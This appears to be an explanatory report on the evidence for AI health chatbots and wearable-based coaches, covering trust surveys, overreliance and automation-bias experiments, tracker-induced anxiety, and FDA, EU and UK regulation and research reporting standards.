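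People are more doubtful about chatbots. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, report how people who used each source rated it:

| Source | Highly accurate | Highly convenient | Highly personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 49% | 52% |
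| Major health websites | 48% | 59% | About 10% or less |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 48% | 23% |

Most users rated chatbots' health information "somewhat accurate", while 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Half of all adults surveyed found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate.

Survey results on trust can differ widely depending on whether they count people who answer "somewhat". Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Health Info Seen as Reliable by Most, Yet Concerns Linger* describes an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 63% of 1,653 adults considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable. That is much higher than Pew's 18%, but Pew's figure leaves out everyone who answered "somewhat". People who think a chatbot is somewhat accurate may also differ in how often they check its answers.

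People find chatbots useful despite doubts about their accuracy. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults about eight health-related reasons for using them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one. Of those users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it unhelpful. Among all adults, 22% used chatbots because of the low cost, and 18% because they wanted information that they were uncomfortable talking about.

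A quarter of the adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer matters most in the second group, because someone wrongly reassured may never see anyone who could correct the mistake.

### Preferring a person to an app

People can dislike a programme that works as well as the one they prefer. In the American diabetes prevention trial, the app and the human coaches had almost identical success rates, but participants rated the human programme higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire. According to EMJ, the app's best score was below the human programme's worst, and the largest gap was in overall satisfaction.

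After 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-coached group would have preferred the app. The app group started in 11 days on average, compared with a median wait of 26 days for human coaching, and could log food or read messages whenever they liked. The human programme met in groups by video, so its participants may have valued one another as well as the coach.

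The app was not designed to hold a conversation, so a language-model coach might narrow the gap in satisfaction. But Bloom's chatbot, which people enjoyed and used for longer, produced no clear increase in activity. Satisfaction predicted results poorly in both trials.

### Can people recognise wrong medical advice?

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others. Physicians had already judged which of the AI answers were accurate.

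Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow advice that could harm them or lead them to seek unnecessary care.

In the experiment, errors in fluent medical prose did not stand out to readers. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but that doesn't help readers spot the errors that remain. Rarer errors could be harder to catch because users have less reason to look for them. However, the participants only said what they would do, and they might have been more careful with their own health.

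In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether a capable chatbot helps people choose the right care. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 UK adults, who had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

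| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their normal sources. Some gave the chatbot too little information, and others did not pick out the right suggestion from the wrong ones. Conventional tests using medical exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how badly real people would do with the chatbots.

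Companies have since replaced all three models. Newer models may ask better questions, which could help a lot, but higher exam scores don't show that they do. The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's objection that a single message is an unfair test of ChatGPT Health. A conversation lets a chatbot ask for missing facts, but in this experiment people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone with a complete written description.

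Connected health records might close some of that gap by supplying facts that users forget to mention. Bean and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because its participants were acting out invented cases and had no records to connect.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical training doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

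The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one. One version of the biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over because of their age. The researchers randomly chose half the clinicians to also see an explanation, which was an X-ray with highlights over the areas that had most influenced the model. The table shows how each kind of advice changed the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

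| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not reliably reduce the harm from the biased model, even though they often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease. They made a difference of about two points, which could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be biased, so some may not have known what to look for.

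Bad advice did more harm than good advice did good. Suppose a hospital's AI performed like the standard model in some cases and like the biased one in others. If a share p of cases got the biased advice, the tool would do net harm without explanations when

11.3 × p > 2.9 × (1 − p)

This is true for any p above about 20%. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying figures are uncertain.

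The model in that study classified images, but a later experiment found much the same problem with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from GPT-4o on six written cases. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free advice or advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Physicians who received the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. All the physicians had completed training in how to use AI, which included checking its output.

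Explanations can even make the problem worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions with a chatbot's answers. People were more likely to rely on an answer that came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation helps people reject a wrong answer only if they can see a fault in the explanation. In the experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. An AI coach that attributes poor recovery to low heart rate variability gives the user no such contradiction to notice.

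### Clinicians and the data patients bring

Doctors see patients' data even when no AI is involved, and their views of it depend on what is measured. In *Physician Attitudes on the Use of Smartwatch Cardiovascular Data in Patient Care*, a survey of 79 physicians, the typical respondent trusted smartwatch step counts and heart rates. In *A Survey on the Perceptions of Puerto Rican Cardiologists*, most respondents favoured smartwatches for detecting atrial fibrillation, but 53% saw accuracy as a limitation.

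AMA (2026) and the medical news service Medscape surveyed 2,222 physicians in six countries. Only 3% had never reviewed wearable data, and about three-quarters thought it offered at least some advantage in caring for patients. But no more than 6% in any country had made it part of their clinical workflow.

| Country | Very or extremely concerned about liability | Very or extremely concerned about accuracy | Use the data in their workflow |
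|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53% | 39% | 1% |
| Canada | 44% | 44% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 37% | 2% |
| United States | 43% | 33% | 6% |
| Spain | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| Germany | 32% | 31% | 5% |

Concern about liability was highest in France, where use was lowest, and lowest in Germany, where use was nearly the highest. But in Spain, concern was fairly low and so was use. German doctors can also prescribe some health apps that insurers pay for, so liability is only part of the explanation.

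Doctors have clear reason to worry about liability, because they may be blamed for missing one abnormal reading in months of heart data, or for the harm from an unnecessary test if they act on a false alarm. Rock Health's *What's your score?* cites the fear of missing a flagged fall or heart rhythm alert as one reason many providers have avoided the data. Rock Health invests in digital health companies, so it has an interest in seeing such obstacles removed.

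Time is the other obstacle. Only 14% of the primary care doctors in the AMA survey thought it very or extremely feasible to review a patient's raw data during a routine visit, compared with 27% of cardiologists. American billing codes for remote monitoring don't cover consumer wearables, so doctors do this work unpaid. The AMA represents doctors and recommends new ways to pay them for this work, but the complaint about time is still plausible. In Rock Health's survey of 8,000 American adults, 59% of wearable owners had already discussed their data with a health care provider at least once.

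AI summaries could save doctors time or take up more of it. A good summary replaces a hundred charts with a few lines, but doctors have to check it against the charts, and the experiments on clinicians suggest that errors will get through if they don't. Xie and colleagues add that patients may consult several systems and favour the most reassuring one. They also warn that doctors may give more attention to patients who bring detailed AI summaries, and these are likely to be the patients who can afford the devices. Xie and colleagues present these predictions as questions for future research.

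### Does tracking make people anxious?

Physicians in the AMA survey worried more, on average, about patient anxiety than about false positives, workload or liability. *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents* (Lee and Calvo, 2026) describes how a device could cause such anxiety. A watch detects a raised pulse and displays a message that its wearer is stressed. The message alarms the wearer, their pulse rises further, and the next reading seems to confirm the message. Lee and Calvo argue that people are less likely to question such a message because sensor data seems objective. They also argue that unrequested alerts are riskier than answers to a user's question because the alerts can arrive at a bad moment.

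The best evidence that a score can affect how people feel comes from an experiment with false scores. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist tracker and told them at random that they had slept well or badly. Those told they had slept badly reported feeling sleepier and less alert during the day. The feedback was unrelated to their actual sleep, so the feedback itself must have caused the difference. Real sleep scores can also be wrong, so some users are told they slept badly when they didn't.

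That experiment involved people who already worried about their sleep, and people with a heart condition may be similarly vulnerable. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Rosman et al., 2024) covers 172 patients, about half of whom used a wearable. One in five of the wearable users felt intense fear and anxiety when alerted to an irregular rhythm. The study did not assign the devices at random, so more anxious patients may have been more likely to buy one.

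Healthy people seem to cope better. In the randomised trial *Effect of wearables on sleep in healthy individuals* (Berryhill et al., 2020), 32 volunteers spent one week with a WHOOP band and one without, and reported better sleep in the week with it. They knew when they were wearing the band, which could have influenced their answers, and a week is too short for a habit of worrying to develop.

*Night Watch* (2026), a survey of 103 Americans aged 50 or over who used a sleep tracker, found that they considered the tracker useful and easy to use. But people who find a tracker upsetting tend to stop wearing it, so a survey of current users would miss many of them.

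These findings are compatible. Tracking probably does most healthy people little psychological harm, but false or ambiguous bad news can make vulnerable people feel worse. A product can't easily detect which users are vulnerable, and people with insomnia or a heart condition have more reason than most to buy a tracker.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

**Showing uncertainty** in AI answers has some experimental support. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

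This remedy works only if the system reports less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. The chatbots that reported high confidence in their assessments of every psychiatric emergency they underestimated would not meet that condition. Users can also lose trust in a product that reports its own failures. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, one patient trusted the watch less partly because it notified him when a recording had failed. He preferred the Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, which he thought looked more like medical equipment.

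**Citing sources** also helped in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, where people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. A source can show that a general medical claim is true, but not that it applies to the reader. For example, a runner whose heart rate variability fell last night can't learn why from a link to a study of it.

**Making people think before they see the advice** reduced reliance on wrong advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most,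 so a company that judges its AI health coach by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

**Checking the facts with the user** is still only a proposal. Lee and Calvo suggest that a coach report "heightened arousal" and ask whether exercise, a meeting, excitement or anxiety might explain it, instead of telling the user they are stressed. The user's answer would supply facts that no sensor records. They also want the coach to show less data and use gentler wording when it detects that the user is anxious, but the coach would have to detect anxiety from the same ambiguous signals. They did not test either idea on users.

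**Referring people to a professional** is the remedy companies' disclaimers already rely on, but the evidence for it is mostly about what people intend to do. *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, a 2026 review, includes a study in which 92% of consumers said they would follow up a device's diagnosis with a health professional. People may act differently, since many of those told to seek emergency care in the pandemic triage study apparently did not. Referrals also add work for doctors who say they lack the time for it, and they don't help a user whom the coach has wrongly told not to worry.

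## What evidence regulators and researchers ask for

In the United States, the evidence a company needs before selling health software depends mainly on the software's intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it through claims, instructions and design. A company can sell a walking coach app without first showing a regulator that it increases walking. To sell software that calculates insulin doses, the company generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that the software is safe and effective.

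### Wellness products in the United States

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out the agency's policy on low-risk products with only wellness uses. A product is too risky for the policy if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people unless special controls are in place.

The policy allows two kinds of claim. A maker may promise general benefits, such as better fitness or sleep, without mentioning a disease. It may also link a healthy habit to a chronic disease if experts widely accept the link and the wording is cautious. An app can say that exercise "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure", but it falls outside the policy if it claims to treat obesity. A single advertising claim can therefore change which rules apply to an app, even if its code stays the same.

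The FDA does not intend to check whether products covered by the policy meet its requirements for medical devices, which include review before sale and reports of injuries. It says that being covered does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, is not a medical device under a 2016 federal law.

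The FDA's 2026 policy allows some wellness wearables to estimate medical-looking numbers. In July 2025, the FDA warned WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The new policy's examples of wellness products include a wristband that estimates blood pressure along with sleep and pulse, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure values. The maker can run the tests itself, and the FDA sets no maximum error. Independent test results can be much less favourable than a company's own, as they were for Apple's VO2 max estimates.

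A wellness app may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The FDA considers what a product does and what appears on its screen as well as how the company advertises it, so a disclaimer alone does not keep a product in the wellness category. These limits are difficult for a language-model coach to meet because the company can't approve every answer in advance, as it can an advertisement, and the coach may well name a disease when a user asks about a racing pulse.

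The policy is also unclear about whether products can refer to specific diseases. It allows claims that mention type 2 diabetes but later excludes products whose labelling refers to specific diseases. The exclusion follows a passage about sensors that estimate bodily measurements, so the FDA may mean it only for those products, but it does not say so in the policy.

### Software whose advice a clinician can check

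Some software that gives advice about disease also escapes device regulation. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of measurements from a sensor system.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
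4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Consumer coaches can't use this exemption, because their advice goes to patients. The FDA treats software that gives patients this kind of advice as a device, although it may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low.

The first condition also rules out much of the data that wearables collect. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In its examples, software that uses the average daily steps of a patient with lung disease can qualify for the exemption, but software that analyses five consecutive gaps between heartbeats can't.

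The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by telling the clinician in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are relevant or missing. One of its examples is an algorithm that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but it fails the condition because the clinician can't see exactly which information it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

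Software for urgent decisions fails too, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows under time pressure.

The FDA published this guidance and the wellness policy on 6 January 2026, then reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for not addressing consumer tools and AI. The reissued version mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might need to describe.

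### A formula and a chatbot under the same condition

Suppose a doctor wants help advising a patient on preventing diabetes. One clinic offers Lee and colleagues' published health-age formula, and another offers a language-model coach. This comparison applies only the fourth condition, since either product could fail one of the others.

| What the doctor needs to review | Health-age formula | Language-model coach |
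|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Steps, pulse, sleep and active minutes | The connected records, but not which of them affected this answer |
| Method | A published equation | A general description of the model and its instructions |
| Evidence | A cohort test, which found a small gain in prediction | Tests of a particular version, perhaps on different questions |
| Application to this patient | The doctor can recalculate every contribution | The doctor can check the stated reasons, but not whether they produced the advice |

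The basic formula could probably meet the condition. A doctor can see that too few steps added 1.2 years, check how many days of data are missing, and disagree with the result. The formula could still be wrong even if a doctor can review it. The optional prediction of insulin resistance is harder to review because it comes from a separate model.

Whether the coach could meet the condition depends on what "basis" means. If it means the reasons that justify the advice, the coach could quote a diabetes guideline, show how the patient's test results match it, and let the doctor reach the same conclusion independently. The FDA's examples of acceptable software include tools that match patients to guidelines in this way. If "basis" means the variables that influenced the software's output, the coach's own explanation is not enough, because language models often give reasons that had no detectable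 effect on their answers. The mammogram example suggests that the FDA wants to know those variables too.

A narrow tool that finds and displays a matching guideline has a reasonable case for exemption, but an AI coach that answers any question from years of mixed records has a weak one.

The condition also concerns what a clinician can review, but busy clinicians may not review it. In the experiments on hospital clinicians and on physicians in Pakistan, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy even when participants had explanations or training. The FDA says some developers may need to test their software with users to find out whether it allows independent review.

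### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI, including chatbots, has so far remained almost entirely outside this system. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the American market used it in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied.

In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, described in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper asks how to assess the risk of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It is not even draft guidance, so it doesn't change what companies must do today. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on judging a system by its competence and on software agents.

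One proposal would let the developer of a general AI model give the FDA a file about the model, and medical device makers could refer to that file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

The paper sorts risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on independence, while a program that adjusts an insulin pump by itself would rank high on both measures.

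### The European Union

European law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, software is a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease, but not if it is meant for lifestyle and well-being.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three of these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it is sold.

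The maker must also provide a clinical evaluation. For software, European guidance divides this into three questions: whether the output has an established link to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether the output is useful for the intended patients and purpose. A new heart-risk score would need evidence on all three, even if the watch supplying the data were very accurate.

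The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, adds to these requirements. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties usually don't apply to an AI wellness coach with no medical purpose. But since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

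The original Act applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply directly. Makers therefore need to check which version is in force when they plan a launch. The existing device rules apply in the meantime, so medical AI still needs clinical evidence.

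### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland largely follows EU rules. The British test of intended purpose is similar, but the older classification rules leave much medical software in class I, where makers can declare their own products compliant. The government plans to move some of that software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.

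Permission to sell a product does not mean that the National Health Service should pay for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what works, publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health products. The framework's 2022 revision has 21 standards and covers AI.

NICE sorts products into three tiers. Tier A is for software that helps services run, such as a rota system. Tier B products help people manage their own health, for example with a diary or general advice on exercise. Tier C products help to diagnose or treat a condition or guide decisions about care, so they need the strongest evidence. NICE asks for studies showing that a tier C product delivers the benefits its maker claims, and evidence that those benefits appear in real use.

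The framework is a guide for buyers and developers and does not legally restrict sales, so British consumers can download a wellness coach that would not meet the NHS's expectations.

### Research standards

Researchers have their own standards, which apply regardless of a product's legal category. The table shows what each standard would add to a study of an AI coach that uses heart rate variability (HRV) to recommend rest days.

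| Standard | Stage | Question it helps to answer about the coach |
|---|---|---|
| V3: verification | Sensor | Does the sensor record the pulse signal correctly? |
| V3: analytical validation | Measurement | Does the software turn that signal into the right HRV for real wearers? |
| V3: clinical validation | Meaning | Does low HRV identify people who need rest? |
| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction model | How did researchers build and test the forecast, and on whom? |
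| DECIDE-AI | Early use with patients | What happens when a small number of people use the coach in practice? |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Which version did participants get, and did it help them? |

Goldsack and colleagues proposed V3 in 2020 to separate three activities that companies often call "validation": verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. Most studies of consumer watches, such as comparisons of HRV with an electrocardiogram, are analytical validation. A watch that measures HRV accurately can still fail clinical validation, because HRV may be too ambiguous to identify who needs rest.

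TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe the participants, missing data, sample size and the model's performance, including calibration. They also report what they did to make the model fair to different groups. Doctors can use this information to judge whether the study included patients like theirs.

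DECIDE-AI (2022) covers studies done between laboratory tests and a large trial. Researchers who follow it report how people used the system, when they ignored it, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. An app that recommends rest days might do well in laboratory tests but send its advice after most users have finished their morning run. A study of 30 people can reveal this problem at lower cost than a trial of 3,000.

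CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to give the software version, explain how they handled poor or missing data, describe how people used the software's output, and report their analysis of its errors. The confusion over how often PEARL chose messages at random shows why such details matter.

Newer checklists cover language models. CHART, published in 2025, is for studies of health advice from chatbots. It lists details researchers should report, such as the model version and the exact questions put to the chatbot.

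All these checklists except V3 concern reporting, and none sets a pass mark. A trial can follow CONSORT-AI fully and still find that the coach doesn't work. A company's claim that its study "meets" a reporting checklist means that readers can judge the evidence, which is useful but doesn't show that the product helps.

### Proposals for personal health chatbots

Two proposals from June 2026 would base oversight on a chatbot's risk. One, by Liu and Liu, would certify chatbots according to what they can do. A chatbot that in practice judges how urgent symptoms are or advises on medication would have to meet the standard for that function, even if the company sold it as a wellness tool.

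Scrutiny would increase when the problem is more severe or urgent, the harm is irreversible, users can easily act on the advice, or more people use the product. The number of users matters because even a rare error can injure many people. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a coach that gives a million answers a day gives about ten dangerous ones each day.

Liu and Liu apply this to a hypothetical mental health app with over a million users aged 13 to 25. The developer would have to test it on crisis scenarios before release and check that it treats different groups fairly. After a critical incident, the company would switch off the faulty feature within 24 hours where possible. It would also notify regulators within 72 hours where legally required. Users would still have access to crisis services. Major changes, such as a new model or data source, might require a fresh assessment.

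They also propose splitting answers to mixed questions. If someone sends blood test results and asks for lifestyle tips, the coach would give the tips and refer the person to a clinician about the results. But a language model may use the blood results when it writes the tips, so the company may have to hide them from the part of the system that writes the tips.

Xie and colleagues focus on patients who bring AI advice to a doctor, and their framework has three layers. The first is a record of which system gave the advice, when, and from what data. The second sets out how clinics should handle the advice, with more checking when it is riskier. The third covers training and responsibility, including the duties of the company that made the chatbot.

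Xie and colleagues call their framework conceptual and say it still needs testing. Liu and Liu say theirs is informed by evidence but partly anticipatory, and they class some parts, such as the ways of enforcing certification, as conceptual. Companies also have voluntary standards, such as the one Winslow and colleagues describe at Google, but a company that writes its own standard can also decide whether it has met it.

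### Should "wellness" advice face stricter rules?

Supporters of light rules argue that strict ones would deprive people of cheap help. Many people can't afford a doctor, face a long wait or live far from a clinic, and some Americans told Pew that they used chatbots for health partly because of the low cost. The FDA's commissioner at the time said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's members include device makers and AI developers, which would benefit from lighter rules. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI could expand care in underserved communities, and that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment.

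The cost of testing matters for low-risk advice too. A two-year trial of every new version of a walking app would make the app expensive and out of date, and the harm it would most likely prevent is minor, such as sore legs.

Critics reply that the wellness label lets medical advice escape testing. Liu and Liu point out that a product labeled non-clinical can avoid review before sale even if it judges symptoms or advises on treatment. People with little money or medical knowledge may be the least able to catch its mistakes, and they do not get affordable care if untested advice sends them to the wrong place. Experts who advised the FDA on mental health products asked for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

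How much a product helps depends largely on what people would do without it. Even mediocre advice may help someone who would otherwise guess. But in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots did no better than those who used their normal sources. A test of current models could find an advantage, which would strengthen the case for light regulation.

In the American diabetes prevention trial, the app matched the human coaches, which supports the hope that apps can provide cheap help. The trial also shows that researchers can test such an app properly, which supports the case for requiring such tests.

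The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Chamber accepts that rules should depend partly on the harm a wrong output could do, and the AMA also calls for risk-based oversight. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health providers and device companies among the commenters.

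The harder disagreement is over what should trigger a test. Companies could avoid a test triggered by their claims by choosing their words carefully, while a test triggered by capabilities would apply to nearly every general chatbot, because nearly all of them will discuss chest pain when asked. A workable rule could require evidence for any medical function that a company promotes, builds a feature for, or knows many users rely on. This would cover an AI health coach with access to medical records without treating every chatbot as a hospital device.

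### Three recommendations compared

The following comparison gives the minimum evidence that a careful user or clinician should want before acting on each recommendation. It is an inference from the standards above, not a statement of what the law requires.

| | "Walk 1,000 more steps" | "Stop eating this food" | "Change your insulin dose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm if wrong | Wasted effort, or injury in someone who is frail or ill | A poorer diet and worry about food | Dangerously low or high blood sugar |
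| Accuracy of the data | A step count that is consistent on one device | Repeated readings for the food and for a realistic substitute | Glucose, carbohydrate and insulin records accurate enough for dosing |
| Evidence of benefit | Good general research on walking | Trials of diets based on such readings, for the outcome the person wants | Clinical studies of this dosing software in people with the same type of diabetes and treatment |
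| Human check | None for most healthy adults | A dietitian if the person cuts out several foods or has a medical condition | The clinician who manages the person's insulin |

"Walk 1,000 more steps", which takes about ten minutes, is good advice for most inactive adults whether or not the AI has read their data correctly, so they don't need a trial of the particular app. Someone with chest pain, a recent injury or a high risk of falling should ask a clinician first. Stronger claims need more evidence. A company that says its AI chooses better prompts than chance should show a comparison with random prompts. If it promises that the steps will take two years off a person's health age, it should show what happened to people who followed the advice.

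**"Stop eating this food"** depends much more on personal data, though it sounds just as harmless. One high reading may reflect a bad day or an inaccurate sensor. Going by the earlier example of porridge and eggs, a careful user without diabetes should want about five tests of the food on different days, with the same portion each time, and about five tests of whatever they would eat instead.

Even a reliable difference in glucose doesn't show that dropping the food will improve health. Someone might replace fruit with cheese and get a flatter glucose curve but a worse diet. Trial results are mixed. One trial found better glucose control, and another found no advantage for weight loss. Eating a smaller portion is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but giving up a food permanently needs a stronger reason. A suspected allergy, however, needs a medical diagnosis.

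**"Change your insulin dose"** needs by far the strongest evidence, because a single error can put someone in hospital. A common formula for a mealtime dose is

dose = carbohydrate / r + (glucose − target) / c

Here r is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and c is how much one unit lowers glucose. Suppose a person has r = 10 grams and c = 50 mg/dL, and their glucose is already on target. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate requires 6 units. If the app records 90 grams by mistake, it suggests 9 units. The 3 extra units could lower glucose by about 150 mg/dL more than intended, enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness. A sensor that reads 16 mg/dL too high would add only about a third of a unit.

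These numbers are invented and are no guide to anyone's dose, but they show that testing the glucose sensor alone is not enough. The nutrition data, the formula, the person's settings and the software's response to a missing reading also need checking. The clinical studies should measure how often blood sugar drops too low as well as average glucose, and the maker should cap the dose the software can suggest.

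The FDA lists software that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose as an example of a medical device. Users should therefore want software that a regulator has authorised for this purpose, with settings from their diabetes team. If a general AI coach suggests taking more insulin, that is at most a reason to call the team, however good the explanation.
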